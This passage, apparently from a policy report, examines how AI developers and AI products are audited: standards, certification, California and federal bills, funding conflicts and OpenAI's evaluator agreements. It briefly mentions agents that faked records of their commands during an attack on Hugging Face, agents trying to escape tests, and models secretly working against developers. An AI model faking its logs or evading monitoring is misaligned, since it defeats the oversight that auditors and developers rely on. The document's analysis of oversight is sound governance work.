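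The author would place this investigation at about AAL-1. The raw records were richer than an AAL-1 auditor would normally see, but the visits were short and OpenAI chose the period and supplied all the data. The work was still worth doing because it gave the public a much fuller account of the attack. METR used about $400,000 in free computing credits to produce that account, about what Brundage and colleagues expect a whole AAL-1 audit to cost.

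### A cheaper method for ordinary systems

The company that built the hospital's scheduler is unlikely to get three months of METR's attention. Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University have designed a prototype for systems like this. It has four parts, and their materials are free to use:

- a responsibility matrix, which sets out who should do what at each stage, from deciding whether to build the system to monitoring it in use
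- interview questions for each group involved, including managers, developers, users and people the system affects
- a maturity matrix, which compares both the work and its results with good practice
- a template for a report that recommends improvements.

At the hospital, an assessor might see in the responsibility matrix that somebody should be monitoring wrong bookings. The manager says the software company does it, the software company says the hospital does, and a clerk says she emails errors to an address but never gets a reply. The assessor would give monitoring a low rating and recommend that the hospital put a named person in charge of it. A few interviews might be enough to find this problem, which no laboratory test of the scheduler would have uncovered.

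Kim and colleagues tried the prototype on a tool that tags business documents at a large private company and on one that helps a government agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts with practical experience of assurance, auditing or governance. The researchers found early evidence that the method was sound and comprehensive, that it worked in two very different organisations and that it could identify problems specific to each system. The trials also showed that assessors need to be flexible and that the stage at which they join a project matters.

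This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. The researchers applied their own method, so the trials don't show whether two independent assessors would give the same system the same rating. The experts could judge whether the method looked useful, but not whether it prevents harm. Kim and colleagues don't claim to have shown that a better process leads to a better system, and they call for larger and longer studies. It would be useful for several teams to assess the same set of perhaps 20 systems, then check whether those with low ratings caused more trouble over the following year.

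### Secrets, delays and stale findings

Companies reasonably worry that auditors will expose their secrets, since an auditor may see model weights, unpublished research and details of security systems, and may work for a competitor next. Mergers raise a similar problem, which companies can handle with a "clean team" that studies confidential information from both sides but stays out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI auditors could work at the company's offices or on laptops the company monitors, with each auditor seeing only part of the material. Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret from the company.

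On-site review protects the evidence from leaks, but readers who can't see that evidence can't check the auditor's conclusions. Tiered disclosure could solve part of this problem by letting a regulator or a second auditor who is bound to secrecy at least check whether METR's conclusions followed from what it saw. McCandlish's argument about a roadmap is a good reason not to publish the details of Anthropic's research, but a much weaker reason to withhold them from such a person.

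Another complaint is that audits would slow down releases. METR's assessment took 11 weeks, and The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training one model in August or September and another in September or October. If every model had to wait for an audit that long, the backlog would keep growing. But much of what an auditor examines stays the same from one model to the next. Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing matters that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year. For a new release or a serious incident, auditors who already knew the company would do a shorter review of whatever had changed.

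Audits would still cause some delay, and Brundage and colleagues want most developers to take part so that the delay doesn't disadvantage only the careful ones. The delay can also be worthwhile, because government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed.

The last objection is that a finding may be out of date within weeks. Brundage and colleagues want software to check the parts of a system that change fastest. It could confirm that customers are using the same model the auditors examined, record every change to the model's settings and alert the auditors when something exceeds the agreed limits. For instance, if the developer gave the model behind the hospital's scheduler a new tool, the auditors would learn of the change the same day and could flag the certificate until they had reviewed it.

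Nobody has agreed on how much a model can change before its certificate lapses. Financial auditors have thresholds for deciding which errors matter, but no equivalent exists for a model that becomes slightly more capable or less likely to follow instructions. If the limit is too strict, certificates will lapse every few days and customers will start to ignore them. If it is too loose, the hospital could be relying on a certificate for a model that behaves quite differently from the one it uses.

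## Who checks the auditors, and who pays them?

Readers of an audit can't see most of the evidence, so they have to trust the auditor. In older industries, somebody checks that auditors are competent and impartial, and rules limit what they can gain by pleasing a client. Firms that certify how organisations manage AI now work under a system like this. Auditors of frontier developers mostly do not, although six American AI companies promised the White House in September to bring in outside auditors or evaluators.

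### The chain behind an ISO certificate

If the company that makes the hospital's scheduler wants a certificate to show its customers, it will probably choose ISO/IEC 42001, a management system standard published in late 2023. The standard requires a company to adopt a policy on AI, make named people responsible for it, assess risks and effects on people, review its own work and correct what goes wrong. A certifier interviews staff and samples records to see whether the company does these things. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check each year.

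ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. According to IEC's *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025), it adds AI-specific rules to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. An auditor who has spent years checking factory quality control may never have had to judge a set of training data. National accreditation bodies such as UKAS can use both standards to decide whether a certifier is fit for the work.

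| Organisation under review | Standard | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| The scheduler's maker | ISO/IEC 42001 | A certifier |
| The certifier | ISO/IEC 17021-1 with ISO/IEC 42006 | An accreditation body, such as UKAS |
| The accreditation body | ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies from other countries |

BSI (2025), Britain's national standards body, presented ISO/IEC 42006 as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers. BSI gains from this warning because it sells certification against ISO/IEC 42001. But the worry about independence is reasonable, because AI developers provide many of the assurance services sold in Britain. In September 2025, the UK government reported that UKAS was still piloting accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers.

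An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation's processes, not the safety of a particular agent. Suppose the maker's own tests find that the scheduler changes the wrong patient's booking in 3% of cases. If the maker records this risk and a manager with the right authority accepts it, the maker may still meet the standard. The hospital would learn of the error rate only by asking for the test results.

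The company pays the certifier that audits it, and the certifier pays the accreditation body that checks it. A British certifier can't shop around for a lenient accreditation body, because UKAS is the only national one, but the company can choose among certifiers.

### A certificate for the agent

Product certification answers more of the hospital's questions because someone tests the product itself. AIUC-1 is an early example for agents. AIUC, the American start-up behind it, sells the certification and also insures agents. It has joined with the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, to offer AIUC-1 together with a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant checks a service company's controls in areas such as security. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the combination promising because it adds quarterly technical tests of the agent to established accounting practice.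 Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance.

Quarterly tests are a big improvement on a three-year certificate, but if the scheduler's developer updates the model every month, two updates could reach the hospital between tests. The hospital should also ask how many tasks the testers ran. AIUC has mixed incentives. As an insurer, it loses money if it certifies a bad agent, but it also sells the certificates and loses customers if the test is too hard.

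Another possibility is to certify the method of testing. A laboratory could earn a quality mark for the way it measures bias, for example, and use it with every client. The UK government considered this and found several drawbacks. Certification of security products under an international scheme called the Common Criteria has taken six months to a year on average, and the cost has put many firms off. Assurance firms also tend to combine methods differently for each client. A mark could give the impression that experts agree on the best method when they do not, and a laboratory might put off improving its method once it was certified.

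### Who could oversee auditors of frontier AI?

Ordinary accreditation is the easiest to extend, because the accreditation bodies already exist. But they need a standard to judge auditors by, and none yet covers a full audit of a frontier developer. A firm could meet every requirement of ISO/IEC 42006 and still be unable to tell from an agent's records whether the agent had tried to escape from a test.

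The United States tightened its oversight of financial auditors after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. The following year, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets auditing standards. Firms that audit companies listed in the United States must register with the board. Its inspectors select finished audits and check whether the evidence in the auditors' working papers supports the conclusion. The board can fine a firm or bar it from auditing these companies.

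Unlike the other approaches, an AI equivalent of the PCAOB could check audits against the evidence that developers redact from public reports, such as METR's on Anthropic. But it would start with a handful of audits and no agreed criteria, whereas PCAOB inspectors can compare an audit with thousands of others and with long-established accounting rules. An AI board would also need a law and have to recruit from the same small group of experts as the auditors it inspected.

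California has chosen lighter oversight. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a public register of AI auditors. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, lets the state designate "independent verification organisations" with proven expertise.

| | AB 1405 | SB 813 |
|---|---|---|
| Main deadline | The register opens by 1 January 2029 | The state sets its criteria by 1 January 2028 |
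| Is it compulsory? | Yes, for anyone who offers, sells or conducts a covered audit from that date | No, auditors choose whether to apply |
| What auditors tell the state | Their services, standards, procedures and accreditations | Their qualifications, methods and measures, and later any changes in funding |
| Penalty | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general | Suspension or loss of the designation |
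| Must AI companies hire an auditor? | The law creates no such duty | The law expressly creates no such duty |

AB 1405 bars auditors from examining their own work and requires them to keep their evidence for ten years (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Their reports must disclose any gaps in the access they had. Anyone can report an auditor for misconduct. An auditor may not assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible for its subject as an employee of the client. An earlier draft also barred auditors from joining the client for 12 months after an audit, but the final version only bars them from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit.

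Registration does not prove competence, and the state must publish a notice saying that registration is not an endorsement. The law also covers only audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research would probably not be covered.

The register might be expensive for small auditors. The agency that will run it estimated that an earlier draft of the law would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). If 50 auditors split $5 million in annual fees equally, each would pay $100,000 a year. The final law differs from that draft, so the cost may too.

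SB 813 comes closer to accreditation because the state will judge an applicant's expertise and independence. The state must also develop procedures for suspending an organisation, taking account of conflicts of interest, misleading reports and lapses in cybersecurity (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The law's value depends on the criteria, which the state has yet to write.

The UK government wants to start with the people who do AI assurance. It plans a consortium that will write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and may later certify or register individuals. The government thinks the market is too immature to benefit fully from accreditation or certified methods, and that a regulated professional body would also be premature.

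In *Going pro?* (2025), Groves, Winecoff and Bogen interviewed 15 professionals and experts for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The interviewees agreed that assurance requires technical, legal and risk-management knowledge, but thought one person was unlikely to have all three in depth. They supported certification but did not agree on who should provide it, and some feared it would not improve audits much. Groves and colleagues recommend separate tracks for different specialisms. That suits a field in which good audits need teams, but a qualified auditor can still work for a firm that depends on one client.

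For frontier AI, a board that inspects finished audits looks most useful, because it would examine the work itself. California's register could supply it with names and records, and an auditing profession could supply trained staff. Until such a board exists, readers mostly have to judge each auditor by its reputation.

### When the company under audit pays

Independent evaluators sign contracts with the companies they examine, which Bauer-Kahan sees as a possible conflict of interest, Jefferson Public Radio reports. She says evaluators have told her that they have to be careful, "because we want them to let us back in". Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

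At that time, a bank that wanted to sell bonds backed by mortgages paid an agency to rate them. The bank could show the bonds to several agencies and hire the one that offered the best rating, so a strict agency risked losing business to a lenient rival. The investors who relied on the rating did not choose the agency and could not easily inspect the mortgages. The official US inquiry into the crisis found that Moody's had downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

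Frontier developers can choose and pay their auditors, as bond issuers do with rating agencies, while the public relies on the result. Bond ratings used a common scale, but AI audits have none in general use (the AI Assurance Levels are still a proposal). A developer can therefore seek an audit limited to a narrow question, which is harder for outsiders to notice than shopping for a good grade.

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point to Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the company whose accounts it checked. They also warn about less obvious ties. An assessor may depend on one company for most of its contracts or hope for a job there, and staff who used to work for a developer may hold shares in it that they can't yet sell. They say research on financial audits shows that such incentives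 systematically tilt findings in management's favour, even without fraud.

SB 813 lets a designated organisation accept market rates from the company it assesses, but forbids any payment that depends on the result. This rules out a bonus for a clean report, but doesn't stop the company from dropping the auditor after a harsh one. An auditor that earns $4 million a year, $1 million of it from one developer, could publish a harsh report, receive its full fee and lose a quarter of its income the following year.

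Groves and colleagues would call this auditor a second party, because they reserve "third party" for reviewers who have no contract with the company. By their definition, many of the auditors that companies hire to fulfil their promise to the White House will not be third parties. ISO/IEC's definition, which most certifiers use, is less strict about who pays.

There are several other ways to pay for audits:

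| Source of money | How it could work | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | Companies and governments contribute to a fund that hires evaluators | A company could stop contributing after a harsh report, or demand a say in whom the fund hires |
| Levy | A law makes every frontier developer contribute | Legislators have to agree on it, and developers abroad may escape it |
| Developer's fee, with a regulator choosing the auditor | The developer can neither pick a lenient auditor nor drop a strict one | The regulator needs expertise and has few qualified auditors to choose from |
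| Insurer | An insurer has the company inspected before agreeing to cover its losses | The insurer has little reason to prevent losses that its policy doesn't cover |
| Donors | Foundations and individuals pay | Donors' priorities decide what evaluators study, and donors can change their minds |

Siegel-Singh favours a pooled fund, and Anthropic has endorsed the idea. A levy would be more secure, and the PCAOB already gets most of its budget from a compulsory fee on listed companies. The amounts need not be large. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of an audit with moderate assurance at $1 million or more, so annual audits of the six companies that made the White House promise might start at about $6 million in total.

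The best evidence for letting someone other than the audited company choose the auditor comes from pollution control. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories went on to pollute less.

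The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't prove that assignment alone would work. A smokestack reading is also much easier to repeat than a three-month study of an AI company. Politics could be another obstacle. After the 2008 crisis, the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to some bonds, but Congress replaced the proposal with a study, and no such board followed.

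After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first TÜV, one of a group of organisations that now inspect everything from cars to medical devices. Insurers that pay for accidents have good reason to want honest inspections. But if an insurer covers the scheduler's maker for up to $5 million, a failure that does $200 million of damage costs the insurer no more than one that does $5 million, so it has no financial reason to spend extra on preventing the larger one. Insurance therefore works much better for wrong bookings than for the catastrophic risks that worry frontier auditors.

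### Paying your own way is not enough

METR shows how independent an evaluator can be when it takes no fees from AI companies. It accepts nothing from them except free use of their models, and it refuses donations from frontier companies' employees. Its money comes from foundations, individual donors, the UK AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office. In August, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months.

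But METR still needs the companies' permission. METR (2026) examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. So an evaluator that takes no fees can still lack control over what it publishes. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship in which evaluators have no uniform rules to rely on.

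In September, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for such rules. They want companies to use evaluators who have full editorial control and who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also suggest that each company admit several groups of evaluators and give them the same access as its own safety staff. The same month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.

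The agreements OpenAI announced with four organisations on 16 November meet some of the letter's requests. They admit several groups, and they give Apollo Research, which will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, a good deal of editorial freedom. According to the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. If Apollo learns something from an employee, it must verify it independently or get OpenAI to confirm it formally before publishing. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

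Access falls further short of what the letter requested. Apollo is sending six people for four months, but OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or commercial reasons. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training through rewards), a narrower task than METR had proposed. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's own tests, and can't publish results about models that only staff use. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI's researchers are the primary audience for Goodfire's work, so it looks more like consulting than auditing.

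thezvi welcomes the agreements but points out that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can choose which staff some assessors speak to and in many cases approves the members of their teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, though the terms that Apollo published support part of the criticism.

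In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly that OpenAI was not providing the access it had promised. He wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's scope as covering only part of one model's training. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and that Apollo could ask for more. He said the evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitoring tools and contact with staff.

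Neither man identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), so outsiders can't tell how serious the gap is. Nightingale, an AI safety non-profit, expects that Apollo will have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. An agreed list of records and systems, with a deadline for each, would have made the disagreement much easier to judge.

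### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also rely on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face.

Korbak says OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says the company told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies.

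In a joint letter, the three wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time and kept board members and senior executives informed. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they also said Wang had told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive email. They urged OpenAI not to use the dismissals as a pretext for dropping its outside assessors.

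OpenAI rejects this account. It said in its statement of 9 October, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* carries in full, that an investigation found the researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information. It also said that the breach of trust went beyond what their letter described and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. OpenAI has not published specifics, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The November agreements show that OpenAI did not abandon outside assessment altogether.

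The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, staff who don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong will probably be more guarded with the next auditor. The company could reduce that problem by giving staff written rules on what they can share and letting auditors interview them without a manager present. AB 1405 would not have helped the three researchers, because its whistleblower protection covers people who work for the auditor, not for the company under audit.

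### Too few evaluators, too close together

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, reports that few outside organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely. The UK government counts more than 524 companies and about 12,500 workers in AI assurance in Britain alone, but independent assessors make up a relatively small part of that market. A firm that checks recruitment software for bias may also not know how to investigate an agent that fakes its own records.

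Apollo's assessment, with six people working for four months, gives a rough idea of the staff required. At that rate, similar work at six companies twice a year would occupy 24 people full-time, and it would cover only the kind of question Apollo is studying. Money alone won't produce these people quickly. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, says METR has to hire and pay staff who might otherwise join the companies it evaluates.

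Evaluators also need better security than a small research group normally has. Earlier this year, attackers stole a METR credential that gave access to public models and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An auditor that held secrets from several developers would be a more tempting target.

The field is also small, and some evaluators have awkward ties to AI companies. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports complaints that some are too close to the companies and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good. Many of its members see advanced AI as a threat to humanity's survival. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano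 joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee has also moved to METR.

These complaints involve two different fears. A tie to a company might make an evaluator too lenient, while a shared belief that AI is dangerous might make one too quick to raise the alarm. METR's donors include some close to effective altruism, such as the German fundraising group Effektiv Spenden, and others with no particular link to it, such as the Packard Foundation. METR has published criticism of both Anthropic and OpenAI, which counts against the charge of leniency but doesn't address the one of alarmism.

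Defenders reply that AI research has always been a small community and that former employees of frontier companies are well placed to judge the models. Excluding them all would remove much of the expertise. California's 12-month rule is a sensible compromise because it would bar the former Anthropic employee from auditing their own recent work but not from every audit. Having a second team with a different background repeat the analysis would help more with shared beliefs.

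Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies review one another's models. This would solve the shortage of expert evaluators, but it would also require companies to show their secrets to their fiercest rivals. Curi reports that some consider the idea unlikely to work.

### Accountants or AI specialists?

Desai argues that the accord the six companies signed has a serious gap because it doesn't define who is qualified to assess them or what counts as independence. So two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. She wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships, use defined criteria and have their work independently reviewed. Accountants and accredited security auditors already work under such rules, so the AI industry would not have to invent them.

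AB 1405 favours accountants. If a licensed accounting firm follows its profession's standards, the law deems it to have met the rules on independence, and also the rules on reporting if its report covers the required subjects. But a licence and a professional code did not prevent Arthur Andersen's audit failures. The accountants' rules became more credible after 2002 because an outside board began to inspect their work.

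AI specialists also object that, although accountants are good at checking whether a control works as the company describes it, nobody is sure which controls are adequate for frontier AI. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that moving from a single model to a group of agents adds so many sources of variation that "it's a mess". Some of Groves and colleagues' interviewees said that standards can limit what an assessor examines.

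The attack on Hugging Face shows what each kind of auditor might have contributed. An accountant could have asked who received the monitoring alert in June, who had authority to stop the test and whether anyone recorded the decision to continue. It took specialists to discover that some of the agents had faked records of their commands. But specialists miss things too. Eric Syphard is head of AI at Booz Allen, a contractor that evaluates AI systems for its clients. He says many evaluations focus on performance and don't measure how much a model's answers vary or how often it creates security flaws in software.

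Desai accepts that an audit needs both kinds of expertise. An accounting firm could check for conflicts of interest, preserve the evidence and examine how managers make decisions, and a group such as METR could design the tests and interpret the models' behaviour. The specialists would need the right to publish a disagreement. Otherwise, the firm that signed the report could overrule the only people who understood the evidence.

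Accountants also have a standard way to report that they didn't get enough evidence, called a disclaimer of opinion. Apollo may need something similar at OpenAI. When a listed company receives a disclaimer, investors and regulators usually demand an explanation, and the company may have trouble raising money. A frontier developer that received one from Apollo could still release its next model the same week.

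## What makes companies submit to an audit?

Frontier developers mostly give auditors access voluntarily and can withdraw it. Four kinds of pressure could make withdrawing it harder: public promises, laws, customers who insist on an audit, and insurers or courts that make accidents more expensive for companies without one. Most of the access auditors have had so far came from promises. An EU law leads to outside testing in some cases, and a stricter bill is before the US Congress. The evidence about customers and insurers comes mainly from cybersecurity.

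### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's xAI. The accord is 308 words long, according to AP's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*.

Business Standard describes four layers of control that the companies promised. On 3 December they met the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

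| Layer | What each company promised in September | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and stop them from entering outside systems | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
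| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the process and receive reports from both the team and the auditor | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The accord contains no common standard, so each auditor will judge a company against controls that the company designed. A company must also hire its auditor a month before it needs to have the internal standards that the auditor would check. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies have not promised to publish the findings, and they face no penalty under the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", if they break their commitments.

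A company could therefore do everything it promised even if it hired an auditor on 31 December, showed the auditor a single product, received the report in 2028 and gave it only to the board committee.

*AISN #83*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, finds that the accord's four commitments add little to what frontier companies had already promised. It gives more weight to the companies' agreement to meet regularly and set standards. Those meetings could eventually produce the missing standard, but they could also get the companies into legal trouble. Plaintiffs have already sued several developers for allegedly agreeing to slow their products' improvement. The Center for AI Safety thinks the accord might in effect protect safety talks from antitrust law. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, warns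 that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns. The accord can't amend antitrust law, so the companies' lawyers have reason to be careful.

The promises could later become law. The signatories accept that it may make sense to codify them "over time", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the beginning of February.

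### How companies kept their promises of 2023

Fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in 2024. They agreed, among other things, to have insiders and outsiders look for dangerous behaviour in their models, to protect the models' weights from theft and to report publicly on capabilities and safety. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked how far all 16 companies had kept their commitments.

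The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words. For each company and indicator, they looked for evidence in what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored all 480 combinations independently. They agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Meta scored 67% and Nvidia 50%, and Apple came last with 13%. The five accord signatories in the study averaged about 71%, which suggests that signatories are better than most at keeping promises. xAI did not make the 2023 commitments.

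Companies did best when a promise was easy to keep or good for business. All 16 described what their models could do, which they would probably have done anyway to attract customers. The average score for marking AI-generated sound and pictures was 92%, but half the companies made no models that produced either and so had little to do. The average score for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. The paper also gives 22.9% for this average, but its company scores fit the lower figure. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their searches for dangerous behaviour had covered every risk named in the commitments.

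A company that scored zero may still have kept its promises. The companies had promised public reports on only some of these matters, and there are good reasons not to publish every detail of a security system. The scores can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave Meta credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms makes some abuse impossible to detect. The study also can't show that the commitments changed what companies did, because nobody knows what they would have done without them.

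Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, suit the companies that make them and let the public check the results, for instance by having each company report after six months. The December dates make the accord more precise than its predecessor. But anyone repeating the study in 2028 would again depend on what the companies chose to publish.

### What European law requires

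The EU's AI Act treats the hospital's scheduler and the model inside it separately. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, look for ways to make them misbehave, reduce serious risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. It doesn't require an outsider to do the testing.

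In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Those who sign must have qualified, independent evaluators test their models, in addition to their own testing. A developer doesn't need an outside evaluator if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the full process, or if the developer has searched properly and found nobody qualified. A public call lasting 20 working days can count as a proper search.

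OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, while xAI signed only its safety chapter. Meta refused, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Under the code, the developer chooses the evaluator, who examines a model rather than the whole company, so the requirement is narrower than the audits Brundage and colleagues propose.

The code has more force than the American accord because a regulator backs it. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion.

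The Act requires a conformity assessment before anyone sells AI built for a high-risk use, such as ranking emergency patients or screening job applicants. The maker usually does this assessment itself. An outside body takes part for some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, and for products that already need outside approval, including many medical devices. A hospital that bought software to rank emergency patients might therefore find that only the maker had assessed it, unless the software also counted as a medical device.

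The EU has amended the Act to give companies more time on high-risk uses:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | 2 August 2025 |
| The Commission's power to fine those developers | 2 August 2026 |
| The same duties for models already on sale before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
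| Duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 |

The Commission has been able to fine model developers for only four months, so it is too early to judge whether the threat of fines has changed how they use outside evaluators.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (House of Representatives, 2026) would make outside audits compulsory in the United States. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in the House on 23 July 2026. It would create two separate checks.

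The first is a yearly compliance audit. It would apply to frontier developers that had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. Each would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire a third party to check whether it follows the plan. The auditor would have the right to access records, systems and staff, though the developer could require the auditor to work on site. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

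A developer that promised very little could pass such an audit easily. The government would set minimum requirements for the plans, and the largest developers would face a further check on whether their plans were good enough. These are companies with revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion over three years. They would have to retain an independent verification organisation licensed by the government. It would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months, and would have to cover models that only the company's staff use.

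The verifier would need to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that one incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Nobody has a reliable way to make that comparison. Two competent verifiers could agree about a model's dangers but put very different values on faster drug research.

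According to the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a developer that broke these rules could pay up to $1 million per violation per day. Keeping an auditor out for 90 days could therefore cost it $90 million. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could temporarily suspend the model. Defying the suspension could cost the developer up to $10 million a day.

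Developers would also have to report a "critical safety incident" to the US government within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. OpenAI took twelve weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare intrusion, but the bill would have covered that case only if the intrusion counted as a "loss of control", which the bill does not define. Even then, the report would have gone to the US government, not Australia's.

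The bill would stop states from imposing their own rules on auditing frontier developers. Crowell & Moring note that Illinois already requires safety audits, and the sponsors name an Illinois law among those they want to replace. If the federal audits were weak, Illinois could not require stricter ones.

OpenAI supports the bill, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The House sent the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill could be ready for a vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The current Congress ends on 3 January, and if the bill hasn't passed by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

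### Anthropic's alternative

Anthropic has been showing members of Congress its own draft bill, which Politico obtained in October. The two bills have much in common, but Anthropic's gives the government less power. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* and Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* describe the draft's main points.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
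|---|---|---|
| Who could assess the largest developers | Organisations licensed by the Commerce Department | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department |
| Who would pay them | The developer, with no link to the result | The developer, with no link to the result |
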